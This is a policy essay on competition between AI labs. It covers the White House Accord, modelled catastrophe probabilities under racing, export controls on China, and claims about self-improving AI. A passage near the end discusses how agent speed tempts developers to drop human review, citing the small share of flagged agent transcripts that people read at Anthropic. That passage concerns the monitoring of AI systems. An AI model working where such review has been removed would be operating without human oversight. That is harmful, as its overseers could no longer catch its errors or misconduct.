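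Six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Gan points out that the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit or penalties. In Gan's model, an agreement of this kind doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. Audits could make the race safer at a given speed. But even if every lab put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, up from 5 percent, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent.

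A binding rule on speed has a much larger effect in the model, stretching the period of rapid progress from 18 to 69 months and lowering the probability of catastrophe to about 4 percent. If one lab adopts the same pace alone, its rivals slow only partly, and the benefit is much smaller. The 75 percent figure is an assumption, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the probabilities.

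Anthropic's decision in November to put off training its next model by at least six weeks has several possible explanations. Fable 5.2 reached the top of the Artificial Analysis index that month, so the company may have felt secure enough to delay. Six weeks is also slightly less than the median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic may instead have needed more time to prepare the new model, or computing power for customers. It may also have wanted to show that its support for pacing was sincere. All of these reasons could be true, and we can't tell from the company's public statements how much each one mattered.

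Researchers cannot observe how Anthropic would have acted in the same month with a larger or smaller lead, but they could compare how long a company tests its models when it is ahead and when it is behind. The comparison would be hard to interpret, because a model that takes first place may also be more dangerous and need longer tests for that reason alone. The best evidence would be internal documents in which managers change a test schedule after learning about a rival. If several companies kept such records and let outside researchers read them, we could learn more than from another year of announcements.

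### Would a larger American lead make AI safer?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, although it has changed the rules several times. Supporters of these controls, including Amodei, argue that slowing Chinese developers preserves the American lead, so American companies can use some of that lead for testing and safety research without losing first place to a government they trust less. AISI makes a narrower version of this argument about cyberattacks, saying that defenders can use the gap to prepare before open models offer the same abilities without the same safeguards.

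In Gan's main scenario, each month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at most 0.083 when labs start from racing speed. If the American labs together delayed by the six months that separated GLM-5.2 from the American frontier, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 59 percent at best. If export controls doubled the lead to 12 months and the labs used all of it, the probability could fall to 32 percent at best. The true benefit would be smaller, because each extra month helps less than the one before. These results support the view that a lead is valuable, but the full slowdown under the common rule takes 51 extra months, far more than any lead in the recent estimates.

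The leading American company can't use the country's whole lead over China to slow down on its own. If China is six months behind and another American company is one month behind, the leader can delay for only about a month before it loses first place. The other five months become available only if the American companies slow down together. Export controls don't affect the race between these companies, so a larger lead over China might result only in faster competition among them.

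Opponents of pursuing a lead argue that it makes governments less willing to ask for caution. Arbel and Tokson point to American officials who present speed as necessary to beat China. Vice President Vance has warned against pausing for safety, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose goals don't quite match those of its users. Arbel and Tokson also warn that talk of a race creates a security dilemma. If they are right, a policy meant to gain time could increase enmity and end up losing that time.

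Those statements show that officials use the race to argue against restraint, but not that the same officials would favour restraint if China were further behind or if the United States had no export controls. A government may want fewer rules for other reasons and find the race a convenient argument.

The small amount of computation used to train Kimi K2.5 suggests that limits on chips don't stop a laggard from training a good model. Arbel and Tokson add that pressure on Chinese labs has led them to use computing power more efficiently. But a laggard that copies others' methods may need much less computation than the company that discovered them. Export controls could also matter more once AI agents do most of the research, since a company short of chips can run fewer agents. The controls may therefore have little effect on the gaps that benchmarks show today but still slow China later.

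Much of the dispute is about what the leader would do with extra time. A six-month lead improves safety if American companies use it for testing, but even a 12-month lead does not if they use it to build the next model sooner. The Accord contains no binding limit on a government's own companies. A government could make controls on rivals more useful by pairing them with such a limit, and it could offer to relax the controls on China in return for a limit that both sides can check.

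### Is the race itself overstated?

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition has no finish line, because neither country could keep a military advantage permanently without attacking the other. Knowledge also spreads so quickly that a leader's progress may help its competitors advance too. In business, customers can switch between similar models on cost or convenience, so being first doesn't secure the market. They accept that an American lead is worth having, but think its costs and benefits should be weighed like those of any other industrial goal.

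So far, the frequent changes at the top of the rankings support the claim about business. The claim that a race needs a finish line is weaker. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms race even though there is no finish line, because each earns more the further ahead it is. A temporary advantage, if valuable enough, can tempt a company to cut safety.

AI that improves itself is the main challenge to Arbel and Tokson's argument. Pistillo and colleagues report that companies expect an early advantage could grow into a lasting one once models help build their successors. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns usually diminish, that hardware and electricity would limit growth, and that a competitor's systems would soon begin improving themselves too. Nobody has yet seen such a process run without human direction, so the evidence can't settle the question. But a company that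 believes the next two years will decide the race has a reason to hurry, even if it is wrong.

Automation also increases the share of time a developer can save by skipping human review. If a research project takes ten months, one of which is human review, skipping the review saves 10 percent of the time. If AI agents make the other work ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 months, and skipping the same review saves more than half. A rival that dropped human review could then work at about twice the speed. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people at Anthropic already look at only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 agent transcripts that its monitoring systems flag each week. This isn't evidence that competition has reduced review, since no company could employ enough people to read everything, but developers should be more tempted to drop the remaining review as agents get faster.

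The speed at which knowledge spreads has mixed effects on the race. Gan finds that if every lab had to publish its findings at once, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, because no lab could get ahead. In practice, knowledge takes months to spread, so labs still benefit from being first, especially if a company can make large profits or start improving its AI automatically in the meantime.

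A leader also risks less by pausing if its rivals only copy it. They can use the pause to catch up with its existing models, but then they have nothing new to copy and can't overtake it without making their own discoveries. Kimi K3's first place in front-end coding suggests that at least one Chinese developer can do more than copy, so an American company that paused until its whole lead was gone could then lose first place.
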